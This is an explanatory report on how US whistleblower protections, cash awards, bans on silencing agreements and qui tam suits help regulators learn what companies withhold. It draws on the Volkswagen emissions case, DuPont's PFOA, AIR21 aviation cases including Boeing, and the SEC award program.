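# Whistleblower protections and rewards as a check on what companies tell regulators

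## Why regulators depend on what companies tell them

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. American lawmakers have encouraged whistleblowers by banning retaliation against them, offering them cash payments, prohibiting contracts that keep them quiet, and letting them sue on the government's behalf. They did so because agencies that oversee cars, aircraft, chemicals, securities and, lately, artificial intelligence learn much of what they know about a product from the company that makes it, and the company may want to withhold information.

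Candor here means telling a regulator everything it needs to know, in time, including what is unfavourable. Insider channels matter most when companies are not candid. An insider channel is any legally recognised route by which a worker's information reaches a regulator, legislature or court without the company's consent.

### The maker's advantage

A manufacturer learns about its product's risks in the ordinary course of business, from its own tests, customers' complaints and long experience. It also knows better than any official what a fix would cost and how long it would take. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, argue that government can rarely reproduce this knowledge, and that trying is slow and expensive. They cite the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to show that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, in which agency chemists tested tobacco,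 paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing they could use. David Kessler, who then ran the agency, found far better information inside the industry.

Legal compulsion is of limited help to regulators. An agency can demand documents only where Congress has given it the power, and it has to know what to ask for. Firms tend to answer only what the agency asks. Coglianese and colleagues write that regulators want a cooperative source who will answer follow-up questions and explain how the information fits together. They have firms in mind, but a willing employee could also do this.

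Car emissions show how far the reliance goes. No manufacturer may sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, the manufacturer runs a published set of laboratory tests, sends in the results, and describes every component that changes how the emission controls behave. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer tests them again. The EPA does some checking of its own, but Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for Congress, put it at only a few dozen vehicles a year. (Aviation has a similar arrangement, and Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.)

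### When silence pays

Coglianese and colleagues treat disclosure as a game between firms in the same industry. Suppose two companies both know of a hazard. Each does best if both keep quiet, since the regulator can use anything it learns from one to justify stricter rules for both. If one talks, the other does better to talk as well. Silence does the firms almost no harm in the short run, so it tends to hold unless one of them would gain from a new rule, perhaps because it can comply more cheaply than its rivals. A secret that only one company holds is safer still, because no competitor can reveal it, although the company's own staff can.

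Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, put numbers on such a decision. DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had entered the water supplies of nearby communities, and they met to decide what to do. They could have installed an incinerator to cut the emissions, at a cost of about $19 million in 1984 money over the life of the project. They went on without it and doubled production. The legal sanctions that DuPont eventually paid, between 1997 and 2017, add up to a little over $1.1 billion. Discounted back to 1984 at 9.8% a year, however, they were worth only about $100 million. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the incinerator pays for itself only when

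*p* × $100 million > $19 million,

that is, when *p* is above 19%. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to health, on a deliberately low estimate, at $369 million, so the incinerator was a bargain for society at any odds. For shareholders it was a poor buy unless detection looked fairly likely.

Shapira and Zingales concede that nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind, and the calculation leaves out damage to reputation. But they have some evidence that the odds were low. In 1991 the EPA let chemical companies report risks late without facing full sanctions, and about 11,000 reports came in, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years together. By their account, DuPont paid the EPA $16.5 million in 2005 for failing to disclose what it knew about PFOA, which is less than the incinerator would have cost, even before any discounting.

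### Volkswagen, 2006 to 2015

Volkswagen actively deceived American regulators about its diesel emissions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company (2017), whose facts Volkswagen accepted as true, its engineers realised in about 2006 that they could not build a diesel car that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the car's emission controls properly during it, but at much reduced strength on the road. Under American law, such software is a defeat device.

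Quite a few people inside the company knew about the function. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that it was "pure" test-cheating and that they could not use it in the American model. That autumn lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, objected again to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November he told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, when the software seemed to be causing hardware failures, engineers explained it to two more senior managers, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

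Outsiders made the discovery, more or less by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that clean diesel was feasible, and in November 2012 it sought a contractor to test diesel cars sold in America. CAFEE, the engine-emissions centre at West Virginia University, took the job and ran the tests from March to May 2013, according to its timeline (CAFEE, 2019). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the centre's researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, yet both passed in the laboratory. The researchers did not find out why the results differed.

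California's air regulator and the EPA spent about a year and a half asking Volkswagen why its cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. Employees offered false technical explanations and supposed software fixes. Supervisors approved a script for a meeting on August 19, 2015, that concealed the defeat device, but one employee disobeyed it and told the Californian officials that the cars controlled emissions differently on the road and on the test bench. Volkswagen formally admitted using the device on September 3. By then it had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States, nearly nine years after the engineers objected and about two and a half years after the first road tests.

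The EPA already knew about defeat devices. It had caught manufacturers using them since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973. More official testing might not have helped, since the European system missed the software too, and Yacobucci describes that system as relying more on government testing before sale.

### Where a report can go

The engineers who objected in 2006 reported inside the firm. An internal report is often the quickest way to get something fixed, but it can reach the person who approved the problem, as theirs did. It also gives the regulator no information, so it is not an insider channel in the sense used here.

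The employee who departed from the script in 2015 made the disclosure to a government body. Officials can test, subpoena, fine and withhold approval, and American whistleblower law mostly aims to get information to them. Telling a newspaper or the public can push a company or a legislature to act when an agency will not, but journalists have no power to inspect, and few American statutes protect private-sector employees who go to the press. A worker who discloses the same facts can therefore be protected, paid or sued, depending on who receives them.

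### Four legal devices

Retaliation is any harm an employer does to a worker because of a report, such as dismissal, demotion or blacklisting. Laws against it cover only protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies under a particular statute depends on what it contains and who receives it. An award is a share of the money a government collects, paid to the person whose information led to the case. A silencing agreement is a contract term that forbids, penalises or discourages reports to authorities. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name for a share of the money recovered.

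| Device and main example | Who acts | What is paid | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection after a report: AIR21, the aviation statute | The worker complains to the Labor Department after retaliation | The employer owes back pay and damages, and must usually give the job back | The Labor Department, subject to appeal in federal court |
| Payment for a report: the award program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The whistleblower sends the SEC a tip | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | The SEC |
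| Ban on silencing agreements: SEC Rule 21F-17 | The SEC brings a case against the firm | The firm pays a penalty to the government; the worker has no automatic share | The SEC or a federal court |
| Private right to sue: the False Claims Act | The relator files suit; the Justice Department may take it over | In most successful cases, 15% to 30% of the recovery goes to the relator | A federal court, unless the parties settle |

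The devices can overlap in one case. The False Claims Act, for instance, also forbids retaliation.

### Origins

The private suit is by far the oldest of these checks. During the Civil War, contractors cheated the Union Army over supplies, and in 1863 Congress passed the False Claims Act, which let any private person sue such a contractor in the government's name and keep half of what the court awarded. Congress cut the rewards sharply in 1943, and the law fell into disuse. After a run of scandals over defence contracts, Congress revived it in 1986 by making defendants liable for triple damages, guaranteeing successful private plaintiffs a minimum share in most cases, and adding protection from retaliation.

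The financial statutes followed later disasters. Enron, an energy trader that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, created the SEC's whistleblower awards, and the SEC added its rule against silencing agreements the next year. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) complain that Congress has always acted only after a catastrophe had happened and nobody had spoken up. They want legislators to write the rules for AI companies before a disaster comparable to Enron.

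### What has to hold for a report to work

A whistleblower statute gets information to a regulator only if someone inside the firm knows about the problem, the law allows that person to report it, and the person is willing to do so. The recipient must then be able to understand the report and act on it, and any sanction that follows must matter to the firm.

People at Volkswagen knew a great deal, but a company can also avoid learning about the harm it may cause. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that environmental law does too little to make firms assess that harm, and burdens those that do with further regulation. A firm in that position has good reason not to run the study, and its employees then have no results to report. A company can also know about a harm but leave little proof that it knew. According to Shapira and Zingales, an in-house lawyer at DuPont held workshops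 on how to avoid creating a paper trail about PFOA.

Whether a matter is reportable depends on what the law already forbids or requires. The defeat device was plainly illegal, but PFOA was a harder case because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let chemicals already in use stay in use. The EPA's own case against DuPont was about information the company had failed to disclose, and an insider there would have found it easier to point to a broken duty to report than to a forbidden emission. Insider channels therefore depend on disclosure duties. Where a company does not have to tell the regulator about a danger, its silence may break no rule that an employee could cite. Sayidali and colleagues see this gap in AI, where many of the most serious risks are not yet illegal and most protection for private-sector workers covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

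Most of the legal measures aim to make employees more willing to report. The Volkswagen engineers were willing to object to a supervisor, but according to the agreed facts, the first disclosure to American regulators came in August 2015. The engineers worked in Germany, and the SEC's awards did not exist in 2006. Employees may have become more willing to speak once it was safer. The BBC's *Volkswagen sets emissions scandal amnesty deadline* (2015) reported that the company would not dismiss staff who contacted its internal investigators by November 30, though it might move them to other duties. Around 50 came forward, according to IndustryWeek. The scandal was already public by then, so the number is weak evidence of how many would have risked exposing it.

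The regulators had laboratories and decades of experience with defeat devices, so a tip from one engineer describing the software would probably have saved them most of those eighteen months of questions. The same kind of tip would be less useful to an agency that had never tested the technology involved. If an agency will not act, a qui tam suit is a partial remedy because the relator can take the case to court alone, but a judge or jury then has to understand the evidence.

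Volkswagen's fines and compensation worldwide total more than €33 billion, according to a Euronews (2025) report on the conviction of four former managers, who could still appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) covers only the criminal fine and civil penalties of that January. The prospect of heavy fines did not stop managers from concealing the software, even after an internal presentation in April 2014 set out what the company might have to pay per vehicle if regulators discovered it. That fits Shapira and Zingales's warning that harsher penalties may strengthen the motive to suppress information. A more immediate threat seems to have had more effect. When the American regulators said they might refuse to certify the 2016 models, supervisors in Germany asked for a briefing, which they got on July 27, 2015. The employee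 spoke up in California 23 days later.

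## Protection from retaliation in aviation under AIR21

A federal law protects workers at American airlines and aircraft manufacturers from retaliation if they speak up, as the Volkswagen employee did in California. Congress passed it in April 2000 as part of the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), and it is now section 42121 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Sarbanes-Oxley uses AIR21's rules of proof, and a bill to protect AI workers would adopt its procedure.

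AIR21 helps only after retaliation has happened. Broader studies of retaliation are more useful than aviation's small caseload for judging whether the prospect of getting a job back makes people more willing to report.

### What the law protects

A hypothetical engineer works for a company that builds aircraft under a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On March 1 she emails her manager that mechanics are skipping a torque check on fasteners in the tail and recording it as done. On June 1 the company dismisses her for poor performance.

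Her email is very likely a protected disclosure. AIR21 protects workers who give the government or their employer information about any violation, or alleged violation, of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on aviation safety. The report can be purely internal. AIR21 also protects workers who testify, and workers who are about to report if their employer knows it.

An employee can be protected under AIR21 even if she is wrong about the violation she reports. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the branch of the Labor Department that investigates these complaints, explains the standard in its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026). The employee must actually believe that the company broke the rules, and a reasonable person with her training and experience could think so too. She doesn't have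 to name the regulation, but her report must be specific enough to investigate, so a general remark that quality is slipping would probably fall short.

The law can also protect a refusal to work. In one case in a Department of Labor digest (2021), a pilot named Hirst asked why his aircraft's maximum weight had gone up from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds. A captain assured him that the change was legal. Hirst asked for that assurance in writing and refused to fly when he did not get it. The airline told him to hand in his manuals and identification, and in 2004 a judge found that it had dismissed him illegally. The judge remarked that a pilot who records defects gets in the way of managers who want flights to leave on time.

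AIR21 does not protect employees who deliberately cause a violation without direction from the company. A mechanic who skipped torque checks on a manager's orders could claim protection for reporting the omission, but not one who skipped them out of laziness. The people who know most about a concealed problem often took part in it, as the Volkswagen engineers did.

### From the complaint to the appeals court

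The engineer has 90 days from her dismissal, until August 30, to complain to the Labor Department. She can do so online or by phone, according to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers. OSHA then notifies the company and the FAA. OSHA must drop the case without investigating if she cannot make an initial showing that her report contributed to her dismissal, or if the company can already prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

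Otherwise OSHA has 60 days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe her. If there is, it issues a preliminary order that gives her the job back, with back pay. The company can object and request a hearing within 30 days, but the objection does not suspend her reinstatement. On paper this is the most powerful part of the law, because she can return to work while the company contests the order. If nobody requests a hearing within those 30 days, the order becomes final and no court can review it.

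An administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department but not for OSHA, hears the evidence. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, which decides on behalf of the Secretary of Labor. The statute calls for a final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing. Either side then has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court for the region where the retaliation happened or where the engineer lived at the time. The two sides can settle any time before the final order, but the Secretary of Labor has to join the agreement.

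If the engineer wins, the company must reinstate her, give her back pay, compensate her for other harm and, at her request, cover her legal costs. If the Secretary of Labor finds that her complaint was frivolous or brought in bad faith, she may owe up to $1,000 towards the company's legal fees. If the company ignores a final order, she or the Labor Department can sue to enforce it, and since May 2024 the FAA can also fine the company.

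AIR21 pays no award for reporting. At best, she ends up roughly where she would have been if she had not sent the email, however many passengers it may have protected. A colleague who reports the same thing and suffers no retaliation gets nothing.

### The FAA's separate track

None of the officials in that sequence decides whether the tail is safe. In *Hoffman v. NetJets Aviation*, also in the Department of Labor's digest, a pilot wanted the judge to rule on a company policy that required pilots to tell management before writing up safety problems. The review board held in 2011 that it could not strike down the policy because the pilot had not proved that he was retaliated against.

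When OSHA receives a complaint, the law requires it to notify the head of the FAA of the allegations and supporting evidence. According to Zuckerman Law, the FAA then investigates the safety complaint under an agreement between the agencies, and it can suspend or revoke certificates and impose fines. The engineer can also report to an FAA inspector or the agency's hotline before anyone retaliates.

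The two tracks can end quite differently. Shi, an employee in China of a Chinese subsidiary of the American company Moog, complained about counterfeit parts that he said had gone into aircraft built in the United States. In 2019 the review board threw out his retaliation claim because he worked abroad. The board noted that the FAA had nevertheless been told of the matter and had investigated it. So the regulator got the information, and the man who supplied it got no remedy. (OSHA now tells its investigators that the law on workers abroad is still developing and that they should not assume such workers are unprotected.)

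### The contributing-factor test

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers rarely write it down, and the engineer's company has given another reason for dismissing her. AIR21 addresses this by dividing the burden of proof. The engineer must first show that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the dismissal. If she does, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even without the report.

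Suppose her last appraisal before March 1 was good, her manager complained in April that she was "not a team player", and her first bad appraisal came in May. The three months between her report and her dismissal are weak evidence on their own, but given these other facts, a judge might well find it more likely than not that the report contributed to her dismissal.

The company answers that it was cutting staff and that she had missed two deadlines. The judge now has to imagine an engineer with the same record who never sent the email, and ask whether the company would have dismissed her too. Let *q* be the probability the judge puts on that. Under an ordinary rule, which would make the engineer prove that she lost her job because of the report and would otherwise have kept it, she wins only if

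*q* < 50%.

Under AIR21 she wins unless *q*, the probability that she would have been dismissed anyway, is high enough to count as clear and convincing. Courts attach no fixed number to that phrase, but if it means 75% and the judge puts *q* at 60%, she loses under the ordinary rule and wins under AIR21. The test matters most when the employer has a plausible but not overwhelming reason for dismissing her. If the employer can show that it dismissed every engineer who missed two deadlines that spring, including several who had reported nothing, it will probably win under either rule.

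Trevor Murray's suit against the bank UBS settled one dispute about this test and raised another. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which takes its burdens of proof directly from AIR21. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities, and federal rules required him to certify that it was independent. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended removing him from his post, and UBS dismissed him. A jury awarded him $903,300.

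The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. A whistleblower has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer was hostile. The hypothetical engineer's manager could have liked her and still dismissed her because her email disrupted the production schedule. UBS had argued that innocent employers would lose cases under this reading. The Court answered that employers can still defend themselves by proving that they would have taken the same action without the report.

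Murray has still not collected damages. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Two of the three Second Circuit judges in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) held that this was too loose, because the report must have helped to cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower, where the report affects how the dismissal comes about but is no part of the reason for it. They also noted that a separate law lets federal employees meet the test by showing only that the official knew of the report and acted within a reasonable time, and that Sarbanes-Oxley is narrower.

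*Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to restore the broader definition, which it argued eight other appeals courts had adopted. On November 24, 2025, the Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The disputed phrase comes from AIR21's text, so an aviation worker in New York may now face a stricter test than one in Seattle.

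### How complaints end

OSHA publishes its results separately for each statute. As of May 2026, the latest year on its statistics page was still fiscal 2023. The figures below come from its tables for 2018 to 2023 and combine its two settlement categories.

| Fiscal year | AIR21 cases opened | Decided | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88 | 101 | 4 | 16 | 73 | 8 |
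| 2019 | 80 | 84 | 1 | 15 | 50 | 18 |
| 2020 | 67 | 83 | 1 | 19 | 54 | 9 |
| 2021 | 57 | 78 | 2 | 12 | 56 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61 | 72 | 3 | 10 | 54 | 5 |
| 2023 | 64 | 66 | 2 | 9 | 43 | 12 |
| Total | 417 | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 |

OSHA found merit in just under 3% of the cases it decided. The parties settled about 17%, workers withdrew 12%, and OSHA dismissed the remaining 68%. Preliminary reinstatement is a powerful remedy on paper, but it depends on a finding for the worker, so OSHA could have ordered it for at most 13 people in six years.

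The table does not show why complaints were dismissed. The company may have had a good reason for its action, the worker may have missed the 90-day filing deadline, or the law may not have covered the employer. Workers can also take a dismissal to a judge. Employers with weak cases have a strong reason to settle before OSHA rules, so some strong complaints are never counted as merit findings. Even so, only about one in five workers gets some kind of positive result from OSHA. Across all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforced in 2023, the figure was nearer one in four, mostly through settlements.

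OSHA's tables don't show how long cases take, but the years in the department's case numbers give some idea. Hirst, the pilot who refused to fly, had a 2003 case number and received a judge's decision in May 2004. *Hoffman* had a 2007 number, and the review board finished with it in March 2011. Shi's case, numbered 2016, failed in December 2019 because he worked in China. Sarbanes-Oxley lets a worker move a slow case to federal court, as Murray did, but AIR21 does not. JD Supra describes a proposal for fiscal 2027 that would leave OSHA with 76 employees, about two-thirds of its present whistleblower staff, to handle claims under the general workplace-safety law.

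### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

People at Boeing had seen parts of this problem years earlier, as the House transportation committee described in its final report on the aircraft in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In December 2015, an engineer asked colleagues by email whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS activate wrongly. Boeing kept the single sensor, and its executives told Congress in 2019 that the company had considered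 such a failure and found the design acceptable under the certification rules.

The engineer's question and the simulator result both stayed inside Boeing. The Boeing employees who did certification work were supposed to represent the FAA and were the workers best placed to inform it, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. According to the committee, several of these representatives knew of the ten-second result, and it found no evidence that any of them passed it on. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

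In other cases, employees gave the FAA incomplete or misleading information. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. As a result, the training and manuals for American pilots did not mention MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

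Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory where Boeing assembled the 737, warned the company about production problems, but not about MCAS. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and recommended stopping the production line, but Boeing did not stop it. He took his concerns to federal agencies only after the crashes. Boeing maintains that the problems he described had nothing to do with the crashes.

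A phone call to the FAA in 2015 might have prevented both accidents, since the ten-second result bore directly on an assumption that the FAA had accepted. But the agency did not always act on what it knew. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions at Boeing's urging. A Boeing engineer who knew that history might reasonably have doubted that a report was worth the risk.

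### Who had protection before 2020

A Boeing engineer who called the FAA in 2015 could not have been sure that AIR21 applied. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2001), the law forbade retaliation by an "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier". Boeing is a manufacturer, not an airline, so the law covered it only if it counted as an airline's contractor, meaning a company that performed "safety-sensitive functions" for the airline under contract.

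It was debatable whether building an aircraft met that description. A worker named Sobhani alleged that the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier had dismissed him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft it had tested in Kansas. OSHA rejected his complaint because Bombardier was not an air carrier. A judge at the Labor Department let the case continue, Bombardier sued to stop it and lost, and the two sides settled in October 2016 without a ruling on the merits. In another case, the department found that a maker of aircraft parts was a contractor to the airlines that bought from it. A Boeing employee therefore had a reasonable argument that the law applied, but could face years of litigation over that question.

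Congress closed most of the gap in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which it passed in response to the MAX. AIR21 now explicitly covers holders of FAA certificates for designing and producing aircraft, along with their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including about systems like MCAS, and prohibits interference with employees who do the FAA's certification work. These provisions probably matter at least as much as the wider coverage. Under the new rules, an engineer who knew about the ten-second result could have pointed to a duty to disclose it.

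The wider coverage has not led to a surge in complaints. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* shows 106 new AIR21 cases in 2017, before the reform, compared with 64 in 2023. The pandemic makes these years hard to compare, and the drop could mean there was less retaliation. But in February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 act reported that Boeing's certification staff could still face retaliation, for instance through pay and furlough rankings.

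The review board has read the law broadly in some recent appeals. The Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* include a June 2024 case in which the board overturned a judge's finding that a worker had not really believed in the violation he reported. They also include a December 2023 case in which the board took the view that the retaliator need not be the whistleblower's own employer. The worker in that case had brought his claim against both a maintenance contractor and the airline Frontier.

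### Barnett and Salehpour

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. He alleged that sharp metal shavings lay near flight-control wiring, that defective parts had gone missing, and that managers pressed him to overlook such problems and punished him when he refused. He complained to OSHA in January 2017 and retired that March. *First Amended Complaint* (Barnett, 2024) describes the case as one of "wrongful retaliation" under AIR21, but Boeing denied retaliating.

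The FAA acted fairly quickly on the safety complaint. In 2017 it confirmed that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts and ordered it to fix the problem. The retaliation case took much longer. OSHA ruled against Barnett, he asked for a hearing, and his case before the Labor Department's judges has a case number from 2021. He died in March 2024 while in Charleston to give evidence, more than seven years after his first complaint and before any judge had decided whether Boeing had retaliated. The police concluded that he had killed himself. After his death, Boeing said that it had dealt with the quality issues he raised and that its engineers had found no effect on safety. In March 2025 his family sued Boeing over his death, and the company settled the suit.

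Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, took his concerns to the FAA in January 2024 and then to the press and a Senate subcommittee, which heard him that April. He said that Boeing had left gaps wider than its own limit of five thousandths of an inch between sections of the 787's fuselage and had used excessive force to close others, which risked weakening the aircraft over time. By his account, managers responded to his complaints by excluding him from meetings and moving him to the 777 programme, where he found further problems.

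Boeing called the claims about the 787 inaccurate. It said that it had put a fuselage through 165,000 simulated flights without finding fatigue, and that it prohibits retaliation. The FAA opened an investigation. A judge can use emails and personnel files to decide whether Boeing retaliated against Salehpour. But evaluating his claim about the gaps takes engineers, measurements and access to Boeing's data, because it depends on how a composite fuselage ages over decades.

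## Cash awards for tips to the SEC

AIR21 would have paid Salehpour nothing even if the FAA had grounded the 787 on his evidence. The SEC, which polices American financial markets, has awarded more than $2 billion for tips since Congress created its program in 2010, including a single award of $279 million in May 2023. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Senate's banking committee reasoned at the time that people who report their employers risk "career suicide" and that the payment should compensate them for it.

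The SEC protects investors, so a dangerous product concerns it only if the company has misled people who buy its shares or other securities. But companies that need money make many claims about their products, so a safety problem can become a matter for the SEC.

### From tip to payment

Suppose a listed company that makes home batteries tells investors that its cells have passed every fire test. One of its engineers has the results of three tests that the cells failed. She can send them to the SEC through its website or on a paper form. To stay anonymous, she needs a lawyer, as Silver Law Group (2026), a firm that represents whistleblowers, points out. The lawyer files the tip for her, and the SEC doesn't have to learn her name until it is ready to pay her an award.

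A whistleblower's tip must be voluntary, meaning she sends it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. It must also be original and come from her own knowledge or analysis. Outsiders can meet that condition too, for instance a short-seller who spots a fraud by studying public accounts. Company lawyers, outside auditors and staff who work mainly in compliance usually cannot claim an award for what they learn on the job, though the rules make some exceptions.

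If the engineer tells her employer first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the date of her internal report, so she keeps her priority over anyone who tips the SEC in between. Going to the press first is riskier. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the SEC's denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but brought the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*).

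Most tips never lead to a case. When one does, the whistleblower may spend years explaining documents and suggesting witnesses. In one case, a client of the law firm Silver Law Group reported a scheme at a large financial institution. The firm says the SEC had not known about the scheme. After a multi-year investigation, the institution settled for more than $75 million, and in 2026 the client received $19.95 million, at most about 27% of the settlement.

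If the SEC wins or settles its case against the battery company and the sanctions exceed $1 million, it posts a notice of covered action on its website, and the engineer then has 90 days to claim an award, according to the SEC. Payment isn't automatic, so she or her lawyer has to watch for the notice. SEC staff review the claim and issue a preliminary determination recommending an award or a denial. She can ask to see the record and contest the recommendation before the SEC issues its final order.

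If the SEC refuses to pay a whistleblower, she can appeal to a federal appeals court. She cannot appeal the amount of an award if it is within the range Congress set. Courts sometimes order the SEC to reconsider a refusal. Corso (2026), in *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster*, reports that in May the D.C. Circuit told the SEC to reconsider a denial that it had not adequately explained, involving a man whose information had led to a successful action.

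### How the SEC sets the amount

If the SEC collects *C* dollars in a case, the awards to all its whistleblowers together, *A*, must satisfy

0.10 × *C* ≤ *A* ≤ 0.30 × *C*.

Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% when it doesn't expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If it collects $10 million from the battery company, the engineer can expect to receive $3 million. She loses the presumption if she took part in the fraud, waited unreasonably long to report it or interfered with the company's own reporting system. The SEC can also pay her less if she gave it little help, or if a maximum award would be against the public interest.

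If the SEC collects $20 million, a whistleblower can receive between $2 million and $6 million. Because the maximum is above $5 million, the presumption that she will get the maximum doesn't apply, and the SEC has to choose a percentage. The presumption ends once collections exceed about $16.7 million, so a larger case can bring a smaller award. A whistleblower in a $16 million case can expect $4.8 million, while one who gets 20% in a $20 million case receives $4 million. Above the $16.7 million threshold, the SEC may not lower the percentage merely because the award would be large.

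The SEC gives the most weight to the importance of the information when deciding whether to award a higher percentage. It also gives credit for helping with the investigation and for using the company's internal reporting system. It may pay more when investors are still losing money, or when the evidence is abroad and would be hard to find without help. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. It reduced none because the whistleblower had interfered with internal reporting.

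Those four people still received awards. The SEC can pay people who took part in the wrongdoing, usually at a lower rate, unless a court has convicted them of a crime connected with the case. Its program is therefore open to insiders as deeply involved as Volkswagen's engineers were.

The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up for the purpose. Sanctions paid by companies and individuals who break the securities laws finance the fund, and the SEC does not deduct awards from the money it returns to victims. The fund paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal 2025, far more than the SEC awarded that year, because much of the money was for earlier awards. It ended the year with about $319 million.

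The fund does not compensate whistleblowers for money a defendant cannot pay. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses in an investigation already under way, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing in that case.

In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives and runs a similar award program, proposed a presumption that it describes as modelled on the SEC's. The rule would automatically pay 30% when the award came to $5 million or less. About 82% of the agency's awards so far have been that size, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Seeks Faster Tipster Payouts for Awards Below $5 Million* (2026).

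### The fall in awards, and two explanations

The figures below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) and, for the number of recipients in earlier years, Wang. An old Ponzi-scheme case inflates the sanctions for 2025, and the SEC's adjusted total for that year is $2.7 billion.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | People paid | Enforcement actions | Sanctions ordered |
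|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 68 | 784 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | 456 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | 348 | $1.1 billion |

In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards in 31 covered actions and denied them to 275 people, nearly six times as many as it paid. Claims often fail because investigators never received or used the claimant's information, or because the claimant never properly submitted it to the SEC. The SEC also barred five people from the program for filing frivolous claims.

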